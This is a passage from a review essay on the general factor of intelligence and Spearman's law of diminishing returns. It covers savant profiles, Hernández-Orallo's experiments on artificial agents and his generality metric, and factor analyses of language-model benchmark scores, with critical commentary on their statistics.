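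Nadia's case is a problem for the simplest bottleneck theory, because a single weak central process would have limited her drawing as well as her speech. Either the weakness lay in something that language needs and drawing doesn't, or drawing requires much less of the shared capacity than speech does. Process overlap theory, with its several executive processes, allows for both.

Some people develop such skills only after an illness or injury. Treffert's 2014 paper mentions a nine-year-old known as Mr. Z, who showed mechanical skills after a bullet wound to the left side of the brain made him mute, deaf and partly paralysed. An eight-year-old boy became an exceptional calendar calculator after surgeons removed the left half of his brain. The cases that drew the most attention were twelve people who developed exceptional artistic or musical skills with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that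 gradually damages the front and sides of the brain.

These are individual case reports, and doctors are far more likely to publish a report on a patient who starts to paint than on one who doesn't. Still, if the reports are accurate, an isolated skill can appear while a person's other abilities are declining.

### Rare profiles and a strong general factor

A rough calculation shows how unusual a savant's profile would be in a population with a general factor. Spearman's ratio of 1 to 4 for music suggests that g accounts for 20% of the variance in a musical skill. If so, and if scores follow a bell curve, about one in 1,650 people whose g is two standard deviations below average (equivalent to an IQ of 70) will be at least two standard deviations above average in that skill. For a test like Completion in Spearman's imaginary table, where g accounts for 64% of the variance, the figure is one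 in a billion.

So we should expect islands of skill mostly in areas that depend little on g. Music, drawing and calendar calculation seem to be such areas, though nobody has measured their g loadings well in the general population. The surveys of autistic people report skills far more often than one in 1,650, partly because they use a much lower standard for what counts as a skill. But the gap between autistic and other people in the laboratory tasks suggests that autism itself also makes profiles more uneven, an effect that this simple model of g and specific abilities leaves out.

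People with such uneven profiles have almost no effect on the general factor in a whole population. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.64, and we replace one person in every thousand with someone who scores two standard deviations below average on one test and three above on the other. The correlation falls only to 0.63. A psychologist who analysed the scores would find practically the same general factor as before, even though each of these people has two scores 75 IQ points apart.

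Savants also do not support Spearman's law, because most of them have low or average general scores. The law predicts that profiles become more uneven as general ability rises, whereas savants show only that a person can have an exceptional skill without high general ability. If profiles like Nadia's were common among people of low ability, they would weaken correlations at the bottom of the range, where Detterman and Daniel found the strongest ones.

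## Generality and the general factor in earlier artificial agents

Unlike a psychologist studying people, a researcher who studies computer programs can generate the whole population and set every task. Hernández-Orallo used this freedom in the first tests of Spearman's law on artificial agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it. His 2016 paper, *Is Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?*, reported an experiment on randomly generated agents. His 2019 paper repeated the experiment with some changes and added programs that people had written to play video games.

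### Random agents and game-playing programs

The random agents occupied a ring of 21 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updated each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and each served as one task. An agent occupied one cell and read the two cells beside it. It could move one place left or right, and could then flip its cell, set it to 0 or 1, or leave it alone. Its reward depended on how many 1s surrounded it, with nearer cells counting for more.

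Hernández-Orallo made 400 agents, each a random sequence of 1 to 20 instructions, and ran each agent under all 256 rules. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.146 when every run started from the same pattern of cells, and 0.125 in the 2019 version, which used random starting patterns. The random programs had a weak general factor because the reward was the same in every task, so agents that happened to write 1s did well under most rules and those that happened to write 0s did badly.

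To remove this advantage, he reversed the reward half the time, so that the agent had to surround itself with 0s instead. Writing 1s now lost as much reward as it gained. He also let the agents read whether their last reward had been above 0.25, because without that information they would all have had the same average score. Among 256 agents of this kind, the mean correlation was 0.004.

After the change, a one-factor model accounted for only 1% of the variance, compared with 16% before, so there was no sizeable general factor. This also rules out a sizeable factor that raises half the scores and lowers the other half, which could leave the mean correlation near zero because the positive and negative correlations would cancel. A general factor among very simple agents can therefore come from a single habit that happens to raise scores in every task.

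The video-game data came from a 2015 competition in which programs played games that their programmers had not seen. The data covered 23 programs and 49 games with five levels each, and each program attempted every level five times. Hernández-Orallo treated each of the 245 levels as a task and used the fraction of attempts won as the score. The mean correlation was 0.106, and 58% of the correlations were positive. This fits other researchers' observation that different programs did best on different games.

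Levels of the same game resemble one another, but only 490 of the 29,890 pairs of tasks come from the same game. Even if those pairs correlated perfectly, they would add less than 0.02 to the mean. The levels that no program ever won are a more serious problem. A column of zeros has no defined correlation, so he added tiny random numbers to all the scores. The columns for those levels therefore contain only random variation, which pulls the mean correlation towards zero. Among the levels that at least one program could win, the general factor was probably somewhat stronger than 0.106 suggests.

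A one-factor model accounted for 22% of the variance in the games, which is weak compared with later systems. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports 66% for language models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

### Comparing more and less able agents

To test Spearman's law, Hernández-Orallo sorted the game programs from lowest to highest average score and divided them into overlapping groups of 20: programs 1 to 20, 2 to 21, and so on up to 4 to 23. He repeated this with groups of 17, 14, 11, 8 and 5. For each group size, he fitted a straight line to the groups' mean correlations. A line that slopes down towards the abler groups would support the law.

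The correlations fell as the groups got smaller. He attributes this to the smaller samples, but a small sample mainly makes a correlation less certain, not lower. Range restriction is a better explanation, because programs with neighbouring ranks differ little in general ability.

Range restriction also affected the 400 random agents, whose correlations were higher in the most and least able groups than in the middle. Groups of equal size don't cover equal ranges of ability. On a bell curve, the variance in the top fifth is about ten times that in the middle fifth. Comparing the middle group with the top one would therefore suggest that the general factor gets stronger with ability, while comparing the bottom group with the middle one would suggest that it gets weaker, as Spearman's law predicts.

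For this reason he tracked how much the agents' average scores varied within each group. This variance and the mean correlation are closely related. If each of N tasks has a variance of 1 and their mean correlation is r, the variance of the agents' average scores is

r + (1 − r) / N

This gives 0.106 + 0.894/245 = 0.110 for the games and 0.128 for the 400 random agents, which match the variances he reports. In the whole population, the variance therefore adds almost no information beyond the correlation.

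The variance of the average scores is more useful within a group, because he had scaled the tasks to a variance of 1 across the whole population, not within each group. Within a group, it mostly measures general variance, while the correlation compares general variance with total variance. If general variance rises from one group to the next and the correlation doesn't, specific variance must have risen too.

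Before he changed the reward, the correlations among the random agents fell slightly from the less able groups to the more able ones, but the variance fell by almost the same amount. He therefore did not count the decline as support for the law. That is reasonable if the law means that g matters less among more able agents, not merely that they differ less in g.

He saw no clear trend among the game programs, although for two of the six group sizes the 95% confidence interval for the slope lies below zero, the direction Spearman predicted. These intervals appear to treat the groups as independent, but neighbouring groups of 14 have 13 members in common, so the intervals are much too narrow. With 23 programs, the data are compatible with a modest trend in either direction.

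### Matching the tasks to the agents

Fogarty and Stankov had argued that a test separates people well only if its difficulty suits them. For the same reason, Hernández-Orallo compared the groups again, using only tasks whose difficulty matched each group's ability. For the 20 least able game programs, for example, these were the 213 easiest levels.

The level numbers assigned by the games' designers correlated with average scores at only −0.03, so he measured a level's difficulty by how rarely the 23 programs won it. With this measure, the confidence interval for the slope lay above zero for two of the six group sizes and included zero for the other four. The five best programs, tested on the 53 hardest levels, had a mean correlation of about 0.13, one of the highest he found for any group.

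This is weak evidence for a reversal of the law. With five programs, a correlation of 0.13 can arise by chance, and the groups still overlap. However, the levels that nobody won count as the hardest, so the more able groups' tasks included the columns of random numbers, which should have lowered their correlations.

The general variance rose with ability for every group size, much more consistently than the correlation did. Strong programs therefore differed from one another on hard levels more than weak ones did, both in general ability and in which levels they won. This is partly arithmetic, because if only strong programs ever win a level, nearly all the variance on it is among them.

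For the random agents, he could define difficulty without using average scores. He measured a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that scored in the top 10% of 400 random programs on that task. With the reversed rewards and difficulty matched this way, the correlations rose slightly with ability, and this time the variance did not explain the rise. The slope was statistically significant but only about 0.01 over the whole range of ability. Even if the effect is real, the general factor would explain only about one percentage point more of the variance among the best agents than among the worst.

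### The conjecture of augmenting returns

Hernández-Orallo found no diminishing returns in either population, and slight hints of the opposite. In 2016 he proposed a reversed version of Spearman's law, the universal law of augmenting returns. Under the 2019 version, the positive manifold is stronger in more able populations of agents, provided the tasks' difficulty suits the agents and separates them.

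He starts with agents that have no competence, whose successes are mostly luck, so their scores on different tasks don't correlate. Correlations can appear only when some agents have an ability that helps in many tasks. He sees no reason for this ability to saturate as agents improve. People write the tests that people take, which limits how hard the questions can be, but tasks for machines could keep getting harder.

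*I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) also argues that, when resources are limited, broad improvement adds more capability than narrow improvement for the same effort. Suppose an agent solves every task up to a difficulty of 10, and each task requires effort equal to its difficulty. Raising this limit to 11 on all tasks takes 10.5 units of effort and adds 1 unit of capability. Spending the same effort on a tenth of the tasks would raise the limit on those to 17.6, but would add only 0.76 units of capability.

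He tested this idea by simulating 200 agents with random results. At first, capability and generality (by a measure explained below) were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. When he kept only the agents that were both capable and economical, the correlation rose to 0.62. The simulation partly builds in this result, because his measures of economy and generality both give agents credit for solving easy tasks. His argument about resources also assumes that all tasks are equally common and equally rewarded. He accepts that specialising is worthwhile when some tasks are much more common than others.

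His caveat that there is "nothing yet to saturate" at this level of ability matters more than the hints in the data. The absence of diminishing returns among these agents is therefore very weak evidence about whether strong agents would show them. He also warns against generalising from two cases.

The condition about difficulty makes the conjecture hard to refute. If a study found weaker correlations among more capable agents, a defender could always reply that the tasks were too easy for them. The conjecture is testable only if researchers decide how to measure difficulty before they see the correlations.

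Even a strong general factor would not show that the agents use a general method. A program can identify the kind of task and pass it to a specialised routine. If it has routines for enough kinds of task, it will do well on almost every task. Hernández-Orallo leaves open whether including such programs in a competition would strengthen the general factor, and notes that they become impractical when the range of tasks is very wide.

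### A measure of generality for one agent

These experiments measured populations, so they could not show whether any particular agent performed evenly across tasks. The variance of an agent's scores is a poor measure of evenness because it also depends on how high the scores are. An agent that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has four times the variance of one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, although the scores are in the same proportions. If an agent either solves or fails each task, the variance depends only on the fraction of tasks it solves.

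Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, base their measure on difficulty instead. They plot the fraction of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty. The area under this curve is the agent's capability. They also calculate the mean difficulty of the tasks it solves, giving each level of difficulty equal weight however many tasks it contains. Then

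spread = √(capability × (2 × mean difficulty solved − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

If an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, its capability equals that difficulty, and the mean difficulty of the tasks it solves is half that. The two terms in the inner brackets then cancel, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. Any other pattern of successes gives a positive spread.

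The following table compares four agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. All four have the same capability. Half of the tasks are verbal and half are spatial.

| What the agent solves | Capability | Mean difficulty solved | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Verbal tasks up to 7.5, spatial tasks up to 2.5 | 5 | 3.125 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
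| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only tasks above 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For the agent that solves half of everything, the calculation is √(5 × (10 − 5)) = 5. The agent in the second row has a tilt of 5, the difference between its verbal and spatial limits, and its spread is half of that. Spread is half of tilt whenever an agent solves everything up to a limit in each of two equally large domains. With more domains of equal size, spread is the standard deviation of the agent's limits. Like tilt, spread measures how uneven a profile is, but it works for any number of domains, and the domains don't have to be named in advance.

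If both limits of the agent in the second row rose by 2, its capability would rise from 5 to 7 and its spread would still be 2.5. An agent can therefore become more capable without becoming more or less general. Researchers can use a measure to look for diminishing returns only if it allows for this.

The curve doesn't distinguish an agent with uneven abilities from an unreliable one. An agent that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty might solve all the verbal tasks and none of the spatial ones, or it might have a 50% chance on every task. In his 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo avoids this by counting a task as solved only if the agent's expected success is above some threshold, such as 70%. That requires several attempts at each task, or some other way of estimating the agent's chances.

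*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) applies the idea to language models, arguing that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. It cites the 2021 measure but defines spread differently, as how widely the difficulties of the tasks an agent solves vary around their mean. For agents that solve every task up to difficulty 2, 5 or 10, the 2025 formula gives spreads of 0.8, 3.2 and 9.1, while the 2021 formula gives zero for all three. Under the 2025 definition, generality would appear to fall as capability rises, even among agents that are all completely general.

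### Whether more capable agents are less general

An agent's possible spread depends on its capability and on the range of difficulties in the test, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale generality to run from −1 to 1. The agent in the top row of the table scores 1, the agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty scores 0, and the agent that solves only the hardest half scores −1. If more capable agents had more uneven profiles, capability and rescaled generality would correlate negatively.

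| Task | Who or what took it | Correlation of capability with generality |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.36 |
| Object recognition | people, macaques and six neural networks | 0.92 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 programs | negative |

In the mazes, people had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. The sample is large enough to rule out all but a weak relationship between capability and generality. Generality still varied considerably between people, and about 13% had negative scores, meaning they did relatively better on the harder mazes.

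In the letter-series test, people continue a sequence of letters or fill in a gap. The researchers calculated each item's difficulty from the length and running time of a program that could produce the series, so difficulty did not depend on people's scores. More capable people were more general, although with 48 people the true correlation could be between about 0.1 and 0.6.

The researchers also gave the series to 12 computer programs. Two of them, which looked for arithmetic progressions, had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed simple ones of other kinds.

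The correlation of 0.92 for object recognition is the least informative of the four. It is based on only eight data points, because the researchers combined 1,472 people into one point and five macaques into another. They also warn that the images covered a narrow range of difficulty. In such a test, a strong performer's curve tends to end in a steep drop, which counts as high generality, so the narrow range could have produced the correlation.

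Diminishing returns appeared only among the iris classifiers, programs that assign 150 flowers to three species by the size of their petals and sepals. The researchers measured a flower's difficulty by how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to another species. The most capable program, a neural network, had a capability of 0.80 and a spread of 0.19, while the most general one had a capability of 0.53 and a spread of 0.11. But the points formed a U shape, which a single correlation summarises badly. The researchers also saw no relevant decline with a second measure of difficulty, based on how many yes-or-no questions it takes to identify a flower.

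The rescaling can also affect these correlations. It compares an agent's squared spread with a reference value, the squared spread of an equally capable agent that solves the same fraction of tasks at every difficulty. For the agent with limits of 7.5 and 2.5, the squared spread is 25% of the reference value. An agent with limits of 10 and 5 has the same tilt and spread, but its squared spread is 33% of its reference value, so it counts as less general. Among equally uneven agents, more capable ones therefore appear less general above the middle of the range and more general below it. Correlations with the unscaled spread would be easier to interpret.

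### Individual generality and the general factor

Individual generality and the general factor are related, but neither determines the other. Hernández-Orallo shows that if every agent in a population is completely general, a positive manifold must appear. In such a population, a more able agent solves every task that a less able one solves, and sometimes others, so no two tasks can correlate negatively. He calculates that when ability and difficulty follow the same bell curve, the mean correlation is about 0.47 between single tasks and above 0.99 between tests made of many randomly grouped tasks.

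However, a positive manifold doesn't require general agents. Suppose some agents solve a random 20% of the tasks at every difficulty, others 50% and others 80%. Their scores on long tests would correlate almost perfectly, yet every agent would have a rescaled generality of zero.

Hernández-Orallo points out that a ceiling effect can make Spearman's law hold even in a population of completely general agents, where no agent has an uneven profile. If the low-ability and high-ability groups each took tests of suitable difficulty, the correlations would be the same in both.

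Spearman's law is about the general factor's share of the variance among different people, so the 2021 results don't refute it. They bear on a separate claim, that abler individuals have more uneven profiles, and they mostly count against that claim. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that they reinterpreted the law in terms of their own measures.

Even for that claim, the evidence is limited. Each of the four tests described above contained a single kind of task, so someone who solves every maze up to a certain difficulty counts as general on the maze test, regardless of their vocabulary. The researchers also analysed more varied material, including collections of different video games and tests of physical and social cognition, and again found no relevant decline in generality as capability rose, but they derived the difficulties for this material from the scores themselves. The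 gaps that matter for gifted students and savants are between domains. Measuring those gaps independently of other people's scores would require putting tasks such as mazes and vocabulary questions on a common scale of difficulty.

The choice of difficulty scale would affect the answer. If we multiplied all the spatial difficulties by three, the agent that solves verbal tasks up to 7.5 and spatial tasks up to 2.5 would have equal limits and count as completely general, although its abilities had not changed. Difficulty could instead depend on how many people fail a task, but generality would then describe how closely an agent's strengths and weaknesses resemble those of people. A poor choice of scale can also make every subject look specialised. In a test of memory for smells, ten rats succeeded almost as often with many smells to remember as with few. Their generality scores were low, probably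 because the number of smells was not what made the task hard.

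## How strong the general factor is in language models

In the main analyses of language models, the mean correlation between tests ranges from 0.56 to 0.79, far higher than among the game-playing programs. Researchers have counted between one and eight factors behind these correlations, and they disagree about whether the largest factor is an ability or mostly reflects model size.

### Early estimates

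Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, credits the first factor analysis of language models to Burnell and colleagues (2023). They analysed the scores of 29 models, released between mid-2021 and early 2023, on 27 tasks. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the scores poorly.

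Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. They expected to find the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model based on those abilities fitted well. Two factors were enough for an acceptable fit: a general one, with an average loading of 0.81, and a narrower one for reading, writing and subject knowledge.

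### Recent models

Two newer analyses use the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers and publishes the scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models and 10 benchmarks from the leaderboard. They chose how many factors to keep using parallel analysis, which compares each factor with those found in a same-sized table of random numbers. Only one factor was larger than its random counterpart, and it accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark.

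*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the same leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The battery had 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks using software tools. Complete scores existed for 96 configurations, each a single model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. All the benchmarks correlated positively with one another, at 0.79 on average, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis again supported a single factor.

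The conversion formula turns a component's share of 79.4% on 12 benchmarks into a mean correlation of 0.78. This is close to the 75% that Haznitrama's team found with factor analysis, which needs no conversion. About three quarters is therefore a reasonable baseline for recent models on mostly text-based benchmarks. However, the two studies are not independent evidence, because they use the same leaderboard and probably many of the same models.

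Krakauer found that the general factor explains 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, and contrasts this with the 40–60% usually reported for people. But a leaderboard mixes small and large models from different years, and this wide range of ability raises the share.

### Why some analyses find several factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks. The factors included everyday language understanding, comprehension of long documents and graduate-level reasoning. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (September 2026) reports three factors across 5,055 models and 858 individual questions: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. Both results may be another way of describing much the same correlations as a single general factor, though they seem to contradict one.

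Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Suppose that half the benchmarks in a battery test mathematics and half test coding, with exactly these correlations. Three descriptions then fit the data equally well. The last column gives each factor's share of the common variance, which is the variance that the factors together explain.

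| Description | Loadings of a mathematics benchmark | Share of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| A general factor, and a contrast between mathematics and coding | 0.86 and 0.23 | 93% and 7% |
| Uncorrelated mathematics and coding factors | 0.77 and 0.44 | 50% and 50% |
| Mathematics and coding factors that correlate at 0.86 | 0.89 and 0 | 50% and 50% |

For instance, in the second row, two mathematics benchmarks should correlate at 0.77² + 0.44² = 0.79, and a mathematics and a coding benchmark at 2 × 0.77 × 0.44 = 0.68. The general factor seems to be missing from this row only because it is divided equally between the other two factors. In the third row, it appears as the high correlation between the factors.

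Analysts call choosing between such descriptions "rotation". Maimon's team assumed uncorrelated factors, and *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* also kept them uncorrelated, using a rotation that makes their loadings as distinct as possible. Neither analysis can show a general factor as such, however strong it is.

The number of benchmarks also affects how many components are kept. Maimon's team partly relied on Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with more variance than a single benchmark. In our example, the contrast between mathematics and coding has a variance of 0.87 with 12 benchmarks, so the rule drops it. With 44 benchmarks and the same correlations, its variance is 2.63, so the rule keeps it. The first component accounts for about three quarters of the variance in both cases.

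Kaiser's rule is lenient for a table of this shape. If 60 models had random scores on 44 tasks, the largest component would still have a variance of about 3. Some of the eight factors are also weak. Social and ethical judgement, for example, has no loading above 0.38. All eight factors reappeared when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random. This is some evidence that the factors are real, but it is limited because the samples shared most of their models and therefore much of their noise.

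### Which models and which benchmarks

The open models in Maimon's sample had 2 to 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training and the usual measure of a model's size. Small and old models can strengthen the general factor because they widen the range of ability, which raises correlations. They can also weaken it because they are more likely to have narrow training. One of them, Flan-T5-XL, was strong in everyday language understanding but weak in specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning, which fits what its developers trained it on.

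Adding new kinds of benchmarks can lower the general factor's share. Haznitrama's team gave about ten recent models a version of Raven's pattern-completion test. When the patterns were pictures, scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Other results in the study also suggest that vision is a separate weakness. On a test of spatial working memory, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers supplemented the image with a text description that contained no new information.

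Zhu's main analysis excludes the leaderboard's only benchmark with images, because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. The baseline of three quarters therefore provides little information about how visual skills relate to other skills.

A set of tests that covers only one field can still have a strong first factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests only creativity, in six domains, and one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance among 83 models. The factor remained when the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning. A high share of variance can therefore reflect how closely the tests in one field are related, and need not extend to tests in other fields.

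### Epoch AI's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses a more varied battery, with video questions, computer use and games alongside mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. We would expect a smaller share from more varied tests, but the way Epoch AI handled missing scores may also have affected it, in either direction. It filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar cases.

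The second component was only about as large as random data could produce. It contrasts tasks in which a model acts over many steps with tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Its largest positive weights are on a benchmark of office work, two benchmarks of operating a computer, and the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

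A colleague of the analyst nicknamed the component "Claudiness" after looking at the weights and recognising Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The component describes the balance of a model's strengths rather than their overall level, so a model with a low score can still be a good agent. All ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so the contrast may not hold for their successors.

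Epoch AI considers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It acknowledges that this support is weak because the component is borderline.

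### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns argues that the general factor is an illusion created by model size. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic problems, sarcasm detection and questions about dates. The mean correlation between the kinds of puzzle was 0.64. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that explained 72% of the common variance, and model size predicted 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. In his preferred analysis, which takes size into account, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

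That analysis also rescaled the scores, stretching the scale near perfect marks and near the level of guessing. Kearns reports that with the new scale but without model size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling split the dominant factor, and adding model size made almost no difference. An even division between factors is also poor evidence against a general factor, as the example of mathematics and coding shows.

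A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative. Kearns predicted each model's score on each kind of puzzle from its size, then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains a good part of the general factor in this sample, but some models still do better than others of the same size across the different kinds of puzzle.

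The part of the general factor that size explains is still real. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, differences in age would raise the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary, because the older children are better at both. Larger models may likewise be better at most things. Controlling for size instead measures how strongly abilities correlate among equally large models. This is unknown for recent commercial models, since most developers don't publish parameter counts.

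### What remains without the general factor

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used data from more than 4,000 open models to separate the general factor from factors specific to each of six benchmarks. In their statistical model, the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the general factor and on the factor specific to that question's benchmark. They also estimated how each factor varies with a language model's size and with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests, usually in a chat format.

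| Factor | Effect of ten times as many parameters | Effect of chat format and instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | +1.05 | −0.22 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | −0.08 | +1.82 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +0.07 | −0.66 |
| Mixed hard puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | −0.05 | −0.03 |
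| "Soft" reasoning (MuSR) | +0.04 | −1.03 |

Increasing a language model's size mainly raises its score on the general factor. Broad knowledge is the only specific factor that also grows substantially with size, presumably because a larger model can store more facts. Specific skill in following instructions depends almost entirely on how developers trained the model. Almost nothing affects the factor specific to BIG-Bench Hard, so models improve on that benchmark through general ability.

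The training associated with better instruction following is also associated with lower specific scores on MuSR. Hardy and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the two skills. This is possible, but the MuSR estimate varied between samples of questions by about as much as its own size. The chat format may also have changed how models presented their answers. Models were not randomly assigned to the training, so other differences between tuned and untuned models could be responsible.

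Specific strengths matter most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor alone, only one model in the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Some of these changes must be noise, because small errors can reorder models with nearly equal scores.

Zhu tested whether the specific part contains anything useful by predicting each benchmark from the other eleven. The average of the others predicted 77% of the variance in the four benchmarks of professional and tool-based work, and three factors predicted 81%. Three factors also did better than the average on most of the other benchmarks, but they did worse with decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall. So there is probably some structure beyond the general factor, though a single average contains most of the information.

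When Zhu adjusted for release date and extracted three factors, the four benchmarks of professional and tool-based work grouped together. This grouping resembles Epoch AI's contrast between agentic and other tasks, but no statistical rule supported keeping three factors, and the loadings were very uncertain. In the unadjusted scores, the second component explained about 8% of the variance. Krakauer's second component explained 7% and separated simple arithmetic and coding from harder mathematics and science, so a small second dimension doesn't measure the same thing in every battery.

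Language models, like people, can score unevenly across tests even when the general factor is strong. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.78, the typical gap between a model's two scores is 0.66 standard deviations, equivalent to 10 points on the IQ scale.

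## Whether the general factor weakens among more capable language models

The general factor's share, about three quarters, comes from samples that mix weak and strong language models. If Spearman's law holds for these systems, the share should be smaller among the strong models alone. Krakauer reports a fall from 92% for models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models released from September 2024 on. But the 64% comes from only four models, and he grouped the models by release date rather than ability.

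### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, starting with GPT-2 in 2019 and ending in December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores existed, because nobody had run the newer benchmarks on early models and developers had stopped running the older ones on recent models. His main analysis therefore uses the 22 models that had scores on all four of these benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

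He divided the models into four periods by the main way developers were improving them. Until early 2023, developers were learning how performance grows with size, and from then until April 2024 they built very large models. From April 2024, more laboratories were competing, and some used mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each input. From September 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering.

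| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share | Variance of the second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 |

When he added GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each.

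Krakauer also added models to the four-benchmark analysis one at a time, in order of release, and recalculated the share at each step. The share stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He explains that this method hides the later decline because the early models stay in the pool.

To find out how much of the general factor comes from all models improving over time, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. On five benchmarks, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, which is good evidence that the general factor is more than a by-product of steady progress.

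Finally, he subtracted the general component from the scores and correlated what remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. He interprets the first pair as a reasoning cluster and the second as an execution cluster.

In his account, the general factor was strongest when every laboratory used the same approach of larger models and more data, so that all skills improved together. It weakened as laboratories specialised and models began to use tools such as code interpreters for routine steps. He concludes that AI is developing a wider range of specialised abilities beneath the general factor rather than moving towards a single general intelligence.

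### What so few models can show

Krakauer calls his statistical conclusions provisional because his samples are small. Samples this small can't establish that the share fell at all. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 among seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. For a correlation of 0.90 among eight models, the interval is 0.53 to 0.98. Averaging the six correlations in each period makes the estimates only slightly more certain, because all six come from the same few models.

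The last period's first component, 64% of the variance among four models, could come from a population with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. In Krakauer's parallel analysis of seven models and four benchmarks, random scores give a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With only four models, random scores reach 64% far more often, and by a rough calculation their first component averages about 60%.

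The variances in the table's last column are also too high. The variances of all the components must add up to 4, because each of the four benchmarks has a variance of 1. In the first period, the first component accounts for 79% of the total, or 3.16, which leaves 0.84 for all the others, but the table lists 1.24 for the second component alone.

The cause seems to be a mismatch in his formulas. He standardises the scores with a software routine that divides by the number of models, n, but calculates the correlations by dividing by n − 1. This multiplies every variance by n/(n − 1), a large increase when n is 3 or 4. The corrected values in the column are 0.83, 0.24, 0.42 and 1.41, and the middle two match those in his appendix. The error doesn't affect the shares, because it cancels when one variance is divided by another.

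After this correction, Kaiser's rule would keep a second component only in the last period, and even that means little. With four models, only three components can have any variance, so their average variance is 1.33, barely below the second component's 1.41.

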